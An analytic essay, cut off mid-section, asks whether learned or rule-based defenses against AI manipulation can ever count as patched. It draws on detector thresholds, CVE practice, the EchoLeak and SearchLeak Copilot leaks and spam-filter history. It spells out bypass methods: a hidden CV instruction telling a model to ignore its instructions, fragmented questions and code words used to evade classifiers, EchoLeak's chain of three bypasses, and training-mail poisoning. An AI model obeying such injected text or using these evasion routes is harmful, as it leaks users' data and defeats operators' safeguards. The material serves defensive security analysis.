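# Can learned or heuristic defenses against manipulation of AI systems ever count as patched?

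## How learned and rule-based defenses work, and how attackers adapt to them

In computer security, a patch is a change to a program that removes a known flaw. People also use the word when an AI developer stops some way of manipulating a model. But the defense the developer improves is often statistical, such as a classifier that has learned from examples what attacks tend to look like, or a list of hand-written rules that catches most of them. The study of attacks on such systems is called adversarial machine learning. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, define the field by attacks that exploit "the statistical, data-based nature of ML systems".

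### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and evasion

Prompt injection is text that an attacker places in content an AI system reads, to make the system follow the attacker instead of its user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) to score job applications. One candidate's CV contains a hidden line telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This can work because the model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one run of text, and only predicts what text comes next. David C contrasts this with databases, where a well-written query keeps commands separate from customer data, whatever the customer types. That separation is a security boundary, meaning that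 the vendor commits to enforcing it and treats any way across it as a flaw to fix. Current language models have no such boundary inside the prompt.

In a jailbreak, the user gets a model to do something its developer trained or set it to refuse. Ho's *Safeguarding AI against 'jailbreaks' and other prompt attacks* gives the mild example of a customer service tool coaxed into producing offensive content. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across many forbidden requests, so the attacker does not need a new one for each question. The programmer Simon Willison complained in 2024 that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. The difference matters in practice because the user in a jailbreak is the attacker and sees the model's answer at once, while the user in a prompt injection is the victim and the attacker may not be part of the conversation.

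Evasion means changing a malicious input so that a detector lets it through, as when a spammer misspells the name of a drug or pads an advertisement with innocent words. The idea is older and more general than prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues list evasion under predictive AI, meaning systems that sort and classify, and prompt injection under generative AI. An attacker needs both when a detector screens the input to a language model, because the text must get past the detector and still steer the model.

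### The main defenses

Keyword rules are the simplest defense. Shire and Kim (2026) wrote a list of them for comparison in *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors. The list has patterns for phrases that override instructions, attempts to extract the system prompt, role-play and encoded text, and a single match blocks the input. This is a heuristic defense, meaning a set of hand-written rules that usually, but not always, tell attacks from legitimate inputs. David C warns against relying on such lists because an attacker has endless ways to rephrase.

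A classifier replaces the list with a model that has learned from labeled examples. It can check the input, the output, or the output in light of the input. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system of this last kind built at the AI company Anthropic, calls it an exchange classifier. Any protection whose behavior comes from training on examples is a learned defense. This includes adversarial training, in which developers train the protected model itself on attacks against it so that it learns to resist them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, OpenAI uses an automated attacker that tries an injection in simulation, adjusts it and tries again. The company then trains new versions of its agent on the attacks that still work.

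Developers also write defensive instructions into the prompt. Microsoft (2025) describes one such technique, Spotlighting. In one form, the developer puts a special character between the words of an outside document and tells the model not to follow instructions in text marked that way. This works only if the model complies, so Microsoft calls it a probabilistic defense, meaning that it makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't stop all of them.

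A deterministic control, by contrast, is a fixed rule that software outside the model enforces, such as denying the model access to a tool. In Microsoft's example, an injected instruction could make a model output a link to an image on the attacker's server, with the user's private text in the web address. The user's browser would then send that text to the server when it tried to load the image. After an outside researcher reported the problem, Microsoft blocked that route in software, so the data cannot leave by it even if the model follows the injected instruction.

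A deterministic control limits what an AI system can do, whatever text it receives. It is easy to confuse with a keyword rule, which also treats the same text the same way every time. But a keyword rule only sorts texts into good and bad, and an attacker can always write another text. Controls that limit actions cover only harms that someone can define as a specific action. Microsoft regards the deterministic detection of prompt injection as an open research problem.

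### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A classifier usually assigns each input a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the input is an attack. The operator picks a threshold, and the system blocks any input that scores at or above it. A false negative is an attack that scores below the threshold and gets through, and a false positive is a legitimate input that gets blocked.

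Lowering a detector's threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless requests. *CT0* (2026) reports results for a fast detector on 2,000 harmful requests and 210 harmless ones in the style of attacks. At a threshold of 0.3, the detector caught 88.9% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 6.7% of the harmless ones. At 0.2, it caught 95.5% and wrongly flagged 16.2%. The lower threshold caught about 130 more harmful requests and flagged about 20 more harmless ones. The detector would wrongly flag a smaller share of everyday requests, but there are vastly more of them.

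Operators often start by deciding what rate of false positives they can accept, and the share of attacks caught then follows from the threshold that gives that rate. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds in their experiments so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges. Their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a month's trial.

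Sometimes no detection threshold both catches attacks reliably and keeps false alarms low. The best detector that Shire and Kim trained had an F1 score of 0.988 on ordinary test data (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect), but it also blocked about 31% of a set of harmless prompts on security-related topics. They tried every threshold, and none brought any of their three trained detectors below 10% false positives on those prompts while keeping F1 at 0.95 or more. In the run they examined, most of the wrongly flagged prompts scored above 0.9, well within the range of the attacks' scores, so a small change in the threshold would not clear them. The keyword list caught only 3.5% of injections in the ordinary test and flagged 22.9% of a larger set of harmless security prompts. Shire and Kim chose these prompts to be hard, so the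 figures don't estimate error rates in daily use. But they do suggest that both the rules and the trained detectors respond in good part to security vocabulary, which attackers can avoid and honest users sometimes need.

### An example with 10,000 inputs

Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs in a week, 100 of them malicious. Its detector catches 95% of the malicious inputs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

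| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 194 | 9,806 | 10,000 |

The detector misses five attacks and flags 99 legitimate inputs, so slightly more than half of its 194 alarms are false. It wrongly flags only one legitimate input in a hundred, but legitimate inputs are much more common than attacks. If attacks were ten times rarer, more than nine alarms in ten would be false. This is why operators are reluctant to lower the threshold to catch more attacks.

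An injection that gets past a detector can still fail, because the model may ignore it. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, under stated conditions, that achieve the attacker's goal. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested whether the injections a detector misses are mostly weak ones by running 210 injections against two small open models with no other protection. Somewhat over 40% worked. On the larger model, the success rate was 44% for injections missed by the larger version of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2, a widely available detector, and 37% for those it caught, a difference within the margin of error. If the five attacks in the example were like these, about two of them would succeed.

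### What happens in the following week

The 95% figure is an average over one week's attacks. The five that passed are the ones this particular detector scores low, not a random sample of the hundred. Attackers can often find out that their attack passed. The jailbreaker reads the answer, and the candidate with the doctored CV gets the interview. Both can then reuse the attack or share it without knowing how the detector works.

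Let *q* be the share of next week's attacks that copy one of those five. Assume that every copy passes and that the remaining attacks resemble last week's. The catch rate is then

0.95 × (1 − *q*).

If half of the attacks are copies, the detector catches 47.5% of attacks. If 90% are copies, it catches 9.5%, and about 90 out of 100 attacks get through. The detector hasn't changed, and it still wrongly flags 1% of legitimate inputs. But the operator sees about 109 alarms that week instead of 194, because missed attacks don't raise alarms.

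Assuming that every copy passes is a mild simplification. A fixed classifier gives identical texts the same score. Attackers who reword the text will produce some versions that fail, but they can drop those and keep the ones that work, which is how the five were singled out.

An adaptive attacker designs attacks this way, using what they know or learn about how a defense behaves. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks that nobody designed against the defense being tested. The benchmark by Shire and Kim is a static test, and they state that their attacker gets no feedback and does not adapt. Inputs also change without any adversary, as users take up new topics and products. Any change over time in the inputs a detector receives is called drift, and it makes the detector's training data out of date. Adaptive attackers also cause drift, by shifting their inputs toward whatever the detector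 misses.

A detector's catch rate depends heavily on the mix of attacks, even before attackers adapt. Biswas set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of one set of harmless prompts, then kept it fixed. At that setting, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 missed 1% of a collection of jailbreak prompts but 69% of injections that sat inside a document and told the model to do something odd but not obviously harmful, such as replying in a cipher. (The jailbreak result somewhat overstates the detector's accuracy, since it also flagged 17% of the harmless prompts in that collection.) *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports an even larger gap. A filter that flags improbable strings of text, used with the same threshold throughout, blocked all of 100 prompts that ended in the same machine-made suffix but none of 100 prompts on the same subjects that another method had optimized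 to read fluently.

Lowering the thresholds would not have fixed the detectors that Biswas studied. The missed attacks had average scores between roughly 0.001 and 0.007, which overlapped with the scores of harmless inputs. These averages are low partly because the thresholds were already very low, and any missed attack must score below the threshold. But even after Biswas retuned the thresholds for injections inside documents, the detectors missed at least 68% of those injections.

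Attackers can also change the form of an attack altogether. Anthropic's earlier system used separate classifiers for the user's input and the model's output, and Cunningham and colleagues describe how testers got around both. To get past the input classifier, testers scattered fragments of a forbidden question through computer code, so that no single part looked harmful, and had the model reassemble it. To get past the output classifier, they had the model answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, which looked harmless without the question. These attacks also made the model less accurate. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one attack of this type and to 32% under another. The gap between the two worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggested that attackers could find versions that reduced accuracy less. Anthropic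 responded with the exchange classifier, which evaluates the question and answer together. Attackers could then study the new classifier and look for ways around it, a process that researchers who test defenses against adaptive attackers have made systematic.

Suppose someone reports the five attacks that got past the detector in the example. The operator can block those five texts by adding their wording to the rule list or by retraining the classifier with them among its examples. But this only changes which texts the detector blocks, so the attacker can look for a sixth that it allows. By contrast, rewording an attack doesn't help against a database whose programmer has separated commands from data, because that separation removes the cause of the flaw. Retraining may also cause a regression, which is a failure in a later version that was absent or repaired in an earlier one. Blocking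 the five reported texts is therefore not enough to call the flaw patched. A stricter standard could require that rewordings of the five also fail, that a determined attacker rarely succeeds, or that no text can get through.

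## What it means to say that a flaw is patched

In ordinary software, a good patch removes the cause of a flaw, and an engineer can check that the cause is gone. SQL injection is the clearest example, and it provides a standard for judging repairs to classifiers and language models.

### SQL injection and the ordinary patch

SQL is the language in which programs query databases. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by customer name, and its programmer built the query by joining pieces of text:

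`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE name = '` + what the visitor typed + `'`

If a visitor types Smith, the database returns Smith's orders. If the visitor types `x' OR '1'='1` instead, the quotation mark after the x ends the name early, and the database treats the rest as a second condition. Since 1 always equals 1, every row meets that condition, and the visitor sees every customer's orders.

With a parameterized query, the program sends the query, `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE name = ?`, separately from the name. The database parses the query first, working out which words are commands, which are names of tables and columns, and where a value will go. It then puts the visitor's text in the reserved place. Because the query's structure is already fixed, the database treats the quotation marks and the word OR as part of the name, whether or not anyone recognizes them as an attack, and finds no orders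 under that name.

To repair the flaw, an engineer finds the line that joins the text, replaces it with a parameterized query, and adds a regression test that enters the malicious name and fails if any orders come back. Developers run that test before every later release. Finally, the vendor publishes the repaired version and closes the record of the flaw. That record often has a number from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue of known flaws. One CVE record, reproduced by Luxembourg's computer incident response center, CIRCL, describes a prompt injection flaw in the software development platform GitLab. It lists versions from 16.0 up to, but not including, 17.6.5 as affected, along with two later ranges. An administrator can check whether the repair is in place by comparing the installed version with those ranges.

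Even so, SQL injection took a long time to go away. David C dates its first description to the 1990s and its peak to around 2010, and says it is now rare in websites. A parameterized query protects only the place where a programmer uses it, so a site with 200 queries has 200 places to check.

### How often ordinary patches are incomplete

Maddie Stone tracked zero-days for Project Zero, Google's security research team. Zero-days are flaws that attackers exploit before the vendor has a patch. In *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, Stone (2021) calls a patch complete if it is both correct and comprehensive. A correct patch prevents all exploitation of the flaw, and a comprehensive patch applies the fix everywhere it is needed, including in all the variants.

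Many patches fall short of this. Six of the 24 exploited zero-days that came to light in 2020 were closely related to already public flaws. Stone (2022) found that at least nine of the 18 zero-days from the first half of 2022 were variants of previously patched flaws. Stone's *The ups and downs of 0-days* (2023) reports that 17 of the 41 zero-days from the whole of 2022 were variants of previously reported flaws.

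These are shares of the exploits that defenders detected, so they don't give the share of all patches that fail. Not every variant resulted from a bad patch, either. One of the six from 2020 was in Apple's font software and resembled a flaw that someone had reported six years earlier in Microsoft's version of the same old code. Stone doubts that Apple could have been expected to notice. Usually, though, the vendor had blocked the path that the reported exploit took and left the underlying flaw in place.

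A flaw in the Windows printing system went through several rounds of attack and repair. In 2019, attackers used one type of message to make a privileged program copy memory to a place of their choosing. In 2020, attackers did the same with another type. Microsoft's patch that June replaced raw memory addresses with offsets, which changed how an attacker would trigger the flaw but didn't remove it. Project Zero reported this in September, with a working example. In January 2021, Microsoft released a fuller patch, which checks that every such copy stays within the message's own memory. The check applies to all messages, including ones that no attacker has tried.

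Patches to conventional software can also be lost or incomplete. Developers of WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari browser, fixed a flaw in 2013 and lost the fix in 2016, and attackers were exploiting the flaw in 2022. In Google's Chrome, an attacker could revive an exploit by changing a couple of lines, and the patch that stopped this introduced another flaw. So incomplete repairs aren't unique to AI. The difference is that, for these software flaws, Stone could usually point to a root cause in the code and describe a change that would have removed it.

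### Four meanings of "fixed"

When a vendor announces that an attack on an AI system is fixed, it may be making any of four claims.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Instance fix | The reported attack input no longer works. | A replay of that input on the new version, repeated if the system's answers vary |
| Family fix | A described family of attacks, including unseen members, no longer works. | A written description of the family, and tests on members that the developers didn't have when they made the repair |
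| Rate fix | The attack success rate of a stated attacker with a stated budget is below a stated limit. | A count of attempts and successes by such attackers, who adapt to the defense |
| Guaranteed fix | No input in a defined set can cause the failure, by proof or by construction. | The proof or design, and a check that the running software matches it |

The parameterized query is a guaranteed fix, and its defined set is everything a visitor can type into that field. The final Windows patch was meant to provide the same kind of guarantee. An instance fix is much easier to show. In a post about companies that hid instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons to make assistants favor them, Microsoft wrote that in multiple cases "previously reported behaviors" no longer worked in Copilot, its AI assistant. This is evidence about those behaviors, but it is little evidence about new ones.

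The recruiter example from the previous section shows why no claim in the table implies the one below it. Suppose the operator of the recruiter's system retrains its detector on the CV with the hidden line, and the detector now blocks that CV. This is an instance fix. The next candidate can word the hidden line as a note from the personnel department, and this fix doesn't ensure that the detector will catch it.

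Now suppose that the operator strips out all invisible text before the model reads a CV. Hidden lines stop working, including ones nobody has written yet, so this is a family fix. If the stripping is reliable, it is even a guaranteed fix for invisible text. But an attacker who is free to choose the method can put the instruction in visible small print at the end of the CV, so that attacker's success rate may hardly fall. The improbable-text filter described earlier had the same weakness against fluent prompts.

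A rate fix still leaves attacks that work. Suppose a vendor sets a limit of 2%, and skilled testers, each given a day, succeed in 1% of their attempts. The vendor has met its limit but knows that successful inputs exist. Someone who finds one can repeat it or publish it, as in the earlier example where copied attacks lowered the detector's catch rate. The vendor therefore has to state, in the budget for a rate fix, whether attackers may share what they find.

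A broader fix doesn't always include a narrower one either. Retraining could lower an attack success rate from 40% to 1% and still leave the originally reported attack working, which would be a rate fix without an instance fix. A guaranteed fix covers only its defined set and its defined failure. For example, a parameterized query doesn't help if the programmer wrote a query that shows visitors the wrong customer's orders.

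Family fixes are the hardest of the four to define, because much depends on who describes the family and when. A vendor that describes it after the repair can define it as whatever attacks the repair happens to stop. A description written before the repair is more useful because later tests on new attacks in the family can show that it is wrong. For a learned defense, those tests cover only a sample of the family, so good results make it likely that most of the other attacks fail too, but can't show that all of them do.

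### Which bypasses a vendor undertakes to repair

Whether a vendor repairs a bypass depends partly on what it promised. Under its criteria for Windows security updates, Microsoft intends to issue an update or guidance for a reported vulnerability that violates the goal of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough. Otherwise, by default, it will only consider a change for a later version of Windows.

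One security boundary in Windows, for instance, keeps one user from reading another's data without authorization. Microsoft makes a similar commitment for some security features, such as the disk encryption tool BitLocker, when it expects no built-in limitation to keep them from serving their purpose. It makes no such commitment for defense-in-depth features, which add protection but may not stop a threat completely. One of these is address space layout randomization, which shuffles the parts of a program in memory so that an attacker can't predict where they are. By default, Microsoft doesn't issue updates for bypasses of these features, on the grounds that a bypass isn't a direct risk by itself. The attacker also needs a flaw in a security boundary, or some other way in.

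A working bypass of a defense-in-depth feature can therefore stay open for years without counting as an unpatched flaw. The policy is reasonable for a feature whose vendor has been open about its limits, but it gives users no promise of repair. The Windows criteria don't cover AI services, but Microsoft also uses the term "defense in depth" for its defenses against prompt injection. It writes that probabilistic measures can provide defense in depth where deterministic ones aren't possible, and it advises developers to design systems on the expectation that some attacks will succeed.

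Microsoft has a separate severity table for AI systems, which rates prompt injection by its consequences. An injection that lets an attacker extract another user's data without any action by that user is critical. If the user has to click something, the rating drops to important. If the attacker can only influence the model's output, Microsoft treats this as a content issue and assesses it separately. The table applies the same ratings to evasion, which it calls input perturbation. So the same wording that gets past the same classifier may be a critical vulnerability in one product and no security vulnerability in another, depending on what the model can access.

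It also follows that a vendor can close a report without making the model any harder to manipulate. Microsoft did something like this when it blocked the image-link route described in the previous section. The block is a guaranteed fix for that route, but it doesn't prevent the injection itself, which could still make the model give the user a false summary. Microsoft says it also looks beyond the reported issue to the general class and its variants, and that it went on to block other routes, including certain untrusted links. Microsoft is therefore claiming a family fix, with the family defined by how the data gets out.

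### What a CVE number records

A CVE number identifies a flaw but doesn't show whether the vendor fixed it, or which of the four kinds of fix the vendor made. Vendors often assign the numbers for their own products, acting as CVE Numbering Authorities. The current version of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in effect since August 25, 2026, has separate sections on determining whether something is a vulnerability and on the judgment of these authorities.

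AI flaws make that judgment harder. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that they often exploit probabilistic systems and fall outside traditional threat models, which complicates classifying, reporting and repairing them. According to CVE Board minutes, the program's AI working group drafted a playbook on when such flaws, including prompt injection, should receive CVE numbers. The group thought most of the problems arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. This fits Microsoft's practice of rating an injection by what the surrounding product lets it do.

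Prompt injection also has an entry in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a catalogue of the types of mistake that lead to flaws. The entry covers software that fails to neutralize input properly when it builds a prompt. According to its guidance, however, the root cause may be a different weakness if the prompt drew on third-party sources that the developer shouldn't have trusted, or if the case is a jailbreak. Because two prompt injections may not share a cause, classifying a flaw as prompt injection is less of a guide to its repair than classifying one as SQL injection, where the type of mistake more or less determines the fix.

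### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, or CVE-2025-32711, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. The company Aim Security found it and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. An attacker only had to send the victim an email. When the victim later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal documents, follow the email's instructions, and leak sensitive details through the web address of an image, as in Microsoft's example in the previous section.

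*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how Aim's researchers got past the three safeguards in their way. The first was a classifier that screened incoming text for prompt injections. The researchers phrased their instructions as if for the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, so the classifier did not flag them. The second was a rule that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it recognized only the usual way of writing a link and missed an alternative notation. The third allowed the browser to load images only from a list of approved sites. It worked as Microsoft had configured it, but the list included services that fetch an outside address on request. The researchers first used one in SharePoint, which required the victim to accept an invitation, and then one in Microsoft Teams, which required no action from the victim.

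The repair took about five months. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems around the flaw in May. Aim published in June, after it considered the repair complete. Microsoft said that it had updated its products "to mitigate this issue", that customers did not need to do anything, and that it was adding more defense-in-depth measures. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft reported no known exploitation of customers.

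Outsiders know less about what Microsoft changed. Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in *EchoLeak* that Copilot now strips embedded images and links in the alternative notation from incoming outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's answers in some contexts. But they worked only from public information and did not reproduce the attack. The public record doesn't help much either, since GCVE's copy of *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) has only a dash for the affected version. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers have no version number to check and no earlier version to compare with the repaired one.

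This evidence supports the claim of an instance fix. The discoverers had reported several chains and were satisfied with the repair before they published, so it probably covers those chains and perhaps close relatives. The claim of a family fix is much harder to defend, because a similar attack worked a year later. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), which the security company Varonis found in Copilot's Enterprise Search. This time the instructions arrived in a link that the victim had to click. Copilot again put private data into an image address, and the browser requested the image before a safeguard had finished neutralizing the answer. The request went to Microsoft's search engine Bing, which was on the approved list, and Bing then fetched the attacker's address.

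Microsoft could fairly reply that SearchLeak was a different flaw. It came in by another route, needed a click and relied on a timing error that EchoLeak did not involve. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes it as an injection combined with two classic web security bugs. If the family is "emails that make Copilot write links in the alternative notation", the 2025 repair may well have held. But if it is "approved Microsoft services that will fetch any address for an attacker", the family included SharePoint and Teams in 2025, and Bing was found to belong to it in 2026. Bing's domain was already on the list of approved sites that Ravia published with the original attack.

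The second description is more useful to a defender because an approved list is finite. Microsoft could examine each service on it, remove those that fetch outside addresses or restrict what they fetch, and so come close to a guaranteed fix for this route. That would take considerable work, since several entries cover every service under a domain. The first safeguard in the chain has no comparable fix, because an attacker can always rephrase the instructions. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that repairing this would take either ad hoc controls or a new design that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data more clearly. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) lists another leak, through a crafted link, which Microsoft patched in August 2026.

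### The copied Proofpoint classifier

CVE-2019-20634 is an unusual record because it concerns a classifier whose behavior an attacker could learn. Proofpoint's email filter wrote details of its spam scoring into message headers. If a message went to an address that didn't exist, a mail server behind the filter could return it with those headers attached, so a sender could collect scores for many emails.

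Researchers used such scores to train a copy of the classifier. They could study the copy without sending anything more to Proofpoint, find out which words it favored, and put those words into new emails. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, they used what they learned to get malicious emails past the live system. The product leaked its scores, and its classifier also gave good scores to some bad emails. The leak made the second weakness much easier to exploit but didn't create it.

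Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) deals mainly with the leak. It lists all versions of the email product as affected and names no repaired version. It recommends that customers turn on recipient verification, which rejects mail to nonexistent addresses before another server can return it with the scores. Customers may also remove the score headers. The public record, MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, describes the flaw as present through September 8, 2019, and also names no repaired version.

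Proofpoint also disputed how much the attack mattered, rating it a low 3.7 out of 10. It said that the score in question was an intermediate one that the product didn't use directly to block spam, and that the vast majority of customers also ran a newer engine. That engine updates its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient, which Proofpoint said prevents attackers from reverse-engineering it in the same way. These are good reasons to think the attack would work less well against a typical customer than it did in the demonstration. But the response includes no test of the newer engine against attackers who had adapted to it, and no attack success rate from before or after the recommended changes.

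The closure therefore supports a narrow guaranteed fix, which is that scores don't leak through mail returned from nonexistent addresses if the customer has set up recipient verification correctly. It supports none of the four claims about the classifier's own mistakes, not even an instance fix, because Proofpoint didn't report replaying the researchers' emails. Some of those emails may have stopped working anyway, since Proofpoint said it updated its spam rules every five minutes. But an attacker who had already trained a copy of the classifier could keep using it, and how long it stayed useful would depend on how much those updates changed the scores.

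## How long spam filters lasted, and what changed the contest

The researchers who copied Proofpoint's classifier used the copy to look for words that made the classifier more likely to let a message through. Spammers had been adding such words to their messages since the early 2000s, so email filtering offers a long record of how a learned defense holds up against people who make money by getting past it.

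### How a naive Bayes filter adds up evidence

The most popular learned filter of those years was naive Bayes. It counts how often each word occurs in mail that people have labeled as spam and in mail they have labeled as legitimate. Suppose that "refinance" appears in 2% of spam and 0.1% of legitimate mail. It is then 20 times as common in spam, and the filter treats it as evidence of spam. To judge a new message, the filter adds up the logarithms of these ratios:

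log odds of spam = ln [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + the sum, over the words in the message, of ln [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

Here P(spam) is the share of all mail that is spam, and P(word | spam) is the share of spam that contains the word. The method is "naive" because it treats words as independent within each kind of mail, although "credit" and "card" tend to occur together. Log odds of *L* correspond to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−*L*), so log odds of 0 correspond to 50%.

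Because the filter only adds up word scores, a spammer can use the good word attack, which leaves the sales pitch unchanged and puts words with negative scores after it. A message that the filter rates 99% likely to be spam has odds of 99 to 1, which is a total score of about 4.6 (ln 99). If the spammer appends ten words worth −0.5 each, the total falls to −0.4, or about a 40% probability of spam, and a filter that blocks at 50% lets the message through. A word worth −0.5 is only about 1.6 times as common in legitimate mail as in spam, so it need not be unusual.

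### Finding the good words

The spammer still has to know which words make the filter more likely to accept a message. In early 2004, John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the filter POPFile, showed one way to find them. According to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), he sent himself the same message 10,000 times, adding a fixed number of random words to each copy. Whenever a copy got through, he used it to train a second, "evil" filter, which learned which words helped messages get past the first.

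In *spam classification breaker*, a discussion on a Python mailing list, one contributor guessed that odd words like "Berkshire" and "Marriott" worked against Graham-Cumming's filter because he had once attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott there. Such words would do little against anyone else's filter. In the same discussion, Graham-Cumming (2004) quotes a critic who replied that a spammer could skip the 10,000 messages and take words from the victim's public posts. The first contributor had, very rarely, seen spam that arrived as a reply to the recipient's own mailing-list message and quoted it in full. Such spam was likely to get through, but attacking filters one at a time took far more effort than sending one text to millions of people, and that effort was the main protection personal filters had.

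A filter that serves millions of people doesn't have this protection, because the same list of words can get spam through to all of them. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) measured how many words the list needs to get half of the blocked spam through. They tested two filters trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labeled. One was naive Bayes, and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up word weights but chooses them to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible.

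| How the attacker finds words | Naive Bayes: words added (test messages) | Maximum entropy: words added (test messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Guess from public texts | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Test words and keep any that help | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Test words and search for the best | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The guesses in the first row are words common in sources such as news articles but rare in spam. Words drawn at random from a dictionary made a message look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already using them. For the other two rows, the attacker constructs a message that the filter only just blocks, then adds one word at a time to see which words get it through. This can take tens of thousands of test messages, and Lowd and Meek point out that even 100,000 is reasonable for a spammer who wants to get 10 million messages through.

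The maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spam messages than naive Bayes in ordinary use, but an attacker who could test words needed only nine to get past it, because it gave some words much larger weights. Its accuracy on ordinary mail did not predict how well it would resist an attacker.

### Retraining, and a game that did not settle

The only effective response Lowd and Meek found was to retrain often. They applied the attack to the spam in a set of 5,000 messages, gave those messages extra weight in the training data and retrained both filters. Before retraining, the attacks had cut the amount of spam the filters blocked by between 63% and nearly 100%. Afterwards, on other messages with the same kind of attack, the filters blocked about as much spam as they had before any attack. But Lowd and Meek did not test an attacker who searches for new words against the retrained filters, and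 they write that they "assume (and hope!)" that retraining can outpace such searches. In the terms used earlier, they showed a family fix for attacks that draw on a known list of words.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game in which both sides adapt. The spammer gains from each message that passes and loses something with each change to it, while the filter's owner loses a little from missed spam and much more from blocked legitimate mail. In one test, on 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages, a standard naive Bayes filter missed 94 spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, it missed all 481. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that checks whether each message might be a disguised version of something more obviously spam. This filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer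 replaced words with synonyms, the new filter missed 164.

These are good results for the defender, but the filter had exact information about which changes the spammer could make and what they cost. The repeated game is more informative about durability. In each round, the spammer studied the current filter and added the best available words, and then the filter was retrained. The two sides never reached a stable outcome. Once the filter had been trained on spam containing certain good words, those words stopped working, so the spammer dropped them. The next filter was trained on spam without those words, so it counted them as good again, and the spammer went back to them. A filter trained only on the latest attacks can lose a repair in this way even if nobody makes a mistake.

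Zdziarski (2008), in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, recalls that most filter authors had expected statistical filters to fight spammers without their help, because these filters adapted. Instead, he writes, machine learning had become "a cat and mouse game between spammers and filter authors".

### Corrupting a filter through its training mail

Retraining also lets attackers influence a filter, because some of the mail it learns from is theirs. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno et al., 2008) tested this on SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads. The attacker sends messages that contain tens of thousands of ordinary words. The recipient correctly labels the messages as spam, and the next time the filter retrains, it raises the spam score of every word in them. Legitimate mail uses those words too, so the filter starts to block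 it, until the filter's owner turns it off.

In a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, 101 attack messages made the filter useless for most people. Those were just 1% of the messages, but they were long. At 2%, the attack messages contained over six times as many words as all the other mail combined, so an operator who checked message length would notice them. An attack aimed at a single message is harder to spot. A company that wants to keep a rival's bid from reaching a customer can send the customer spam that mentions the rival's name, products and staff. In a test with 300 attack messages, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in a chosen legitimate message changed how the filter classified it in 60% of cases.

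Nelson and colleagues proposed measuring how each new message affects the filter's accuracy and refusing to train on those that reduce it. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes an earlier suggestion, to treat as neutral the words that any attacker could guess. It is unclear whether anyone needed these defenses at the time. Mason responded in *interesting paper* (2008), a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, that the attack closely resembled one published in 2004 and that he hadn't seen spammers using it. This fits the incentives, because a spammer who wrecks one person's filter does work that every other spammer can benefit from.

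### Which tricks died out and which survived

*Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006), by Calton Pu and Steve Webb, is the main evidence of what spammers actually did, as opposed to what laboratory attacks show they could do. Pu and Webb ran several years of spam, averaging about 39,000 messages a month, through SpamAssassin, an open-source filter that adds up the scores of hundreds of hand-written rules. Each rule looks for a particular trick or telltale sign, so the monthly share of messages that match it shows whether spammers were still using that trick.

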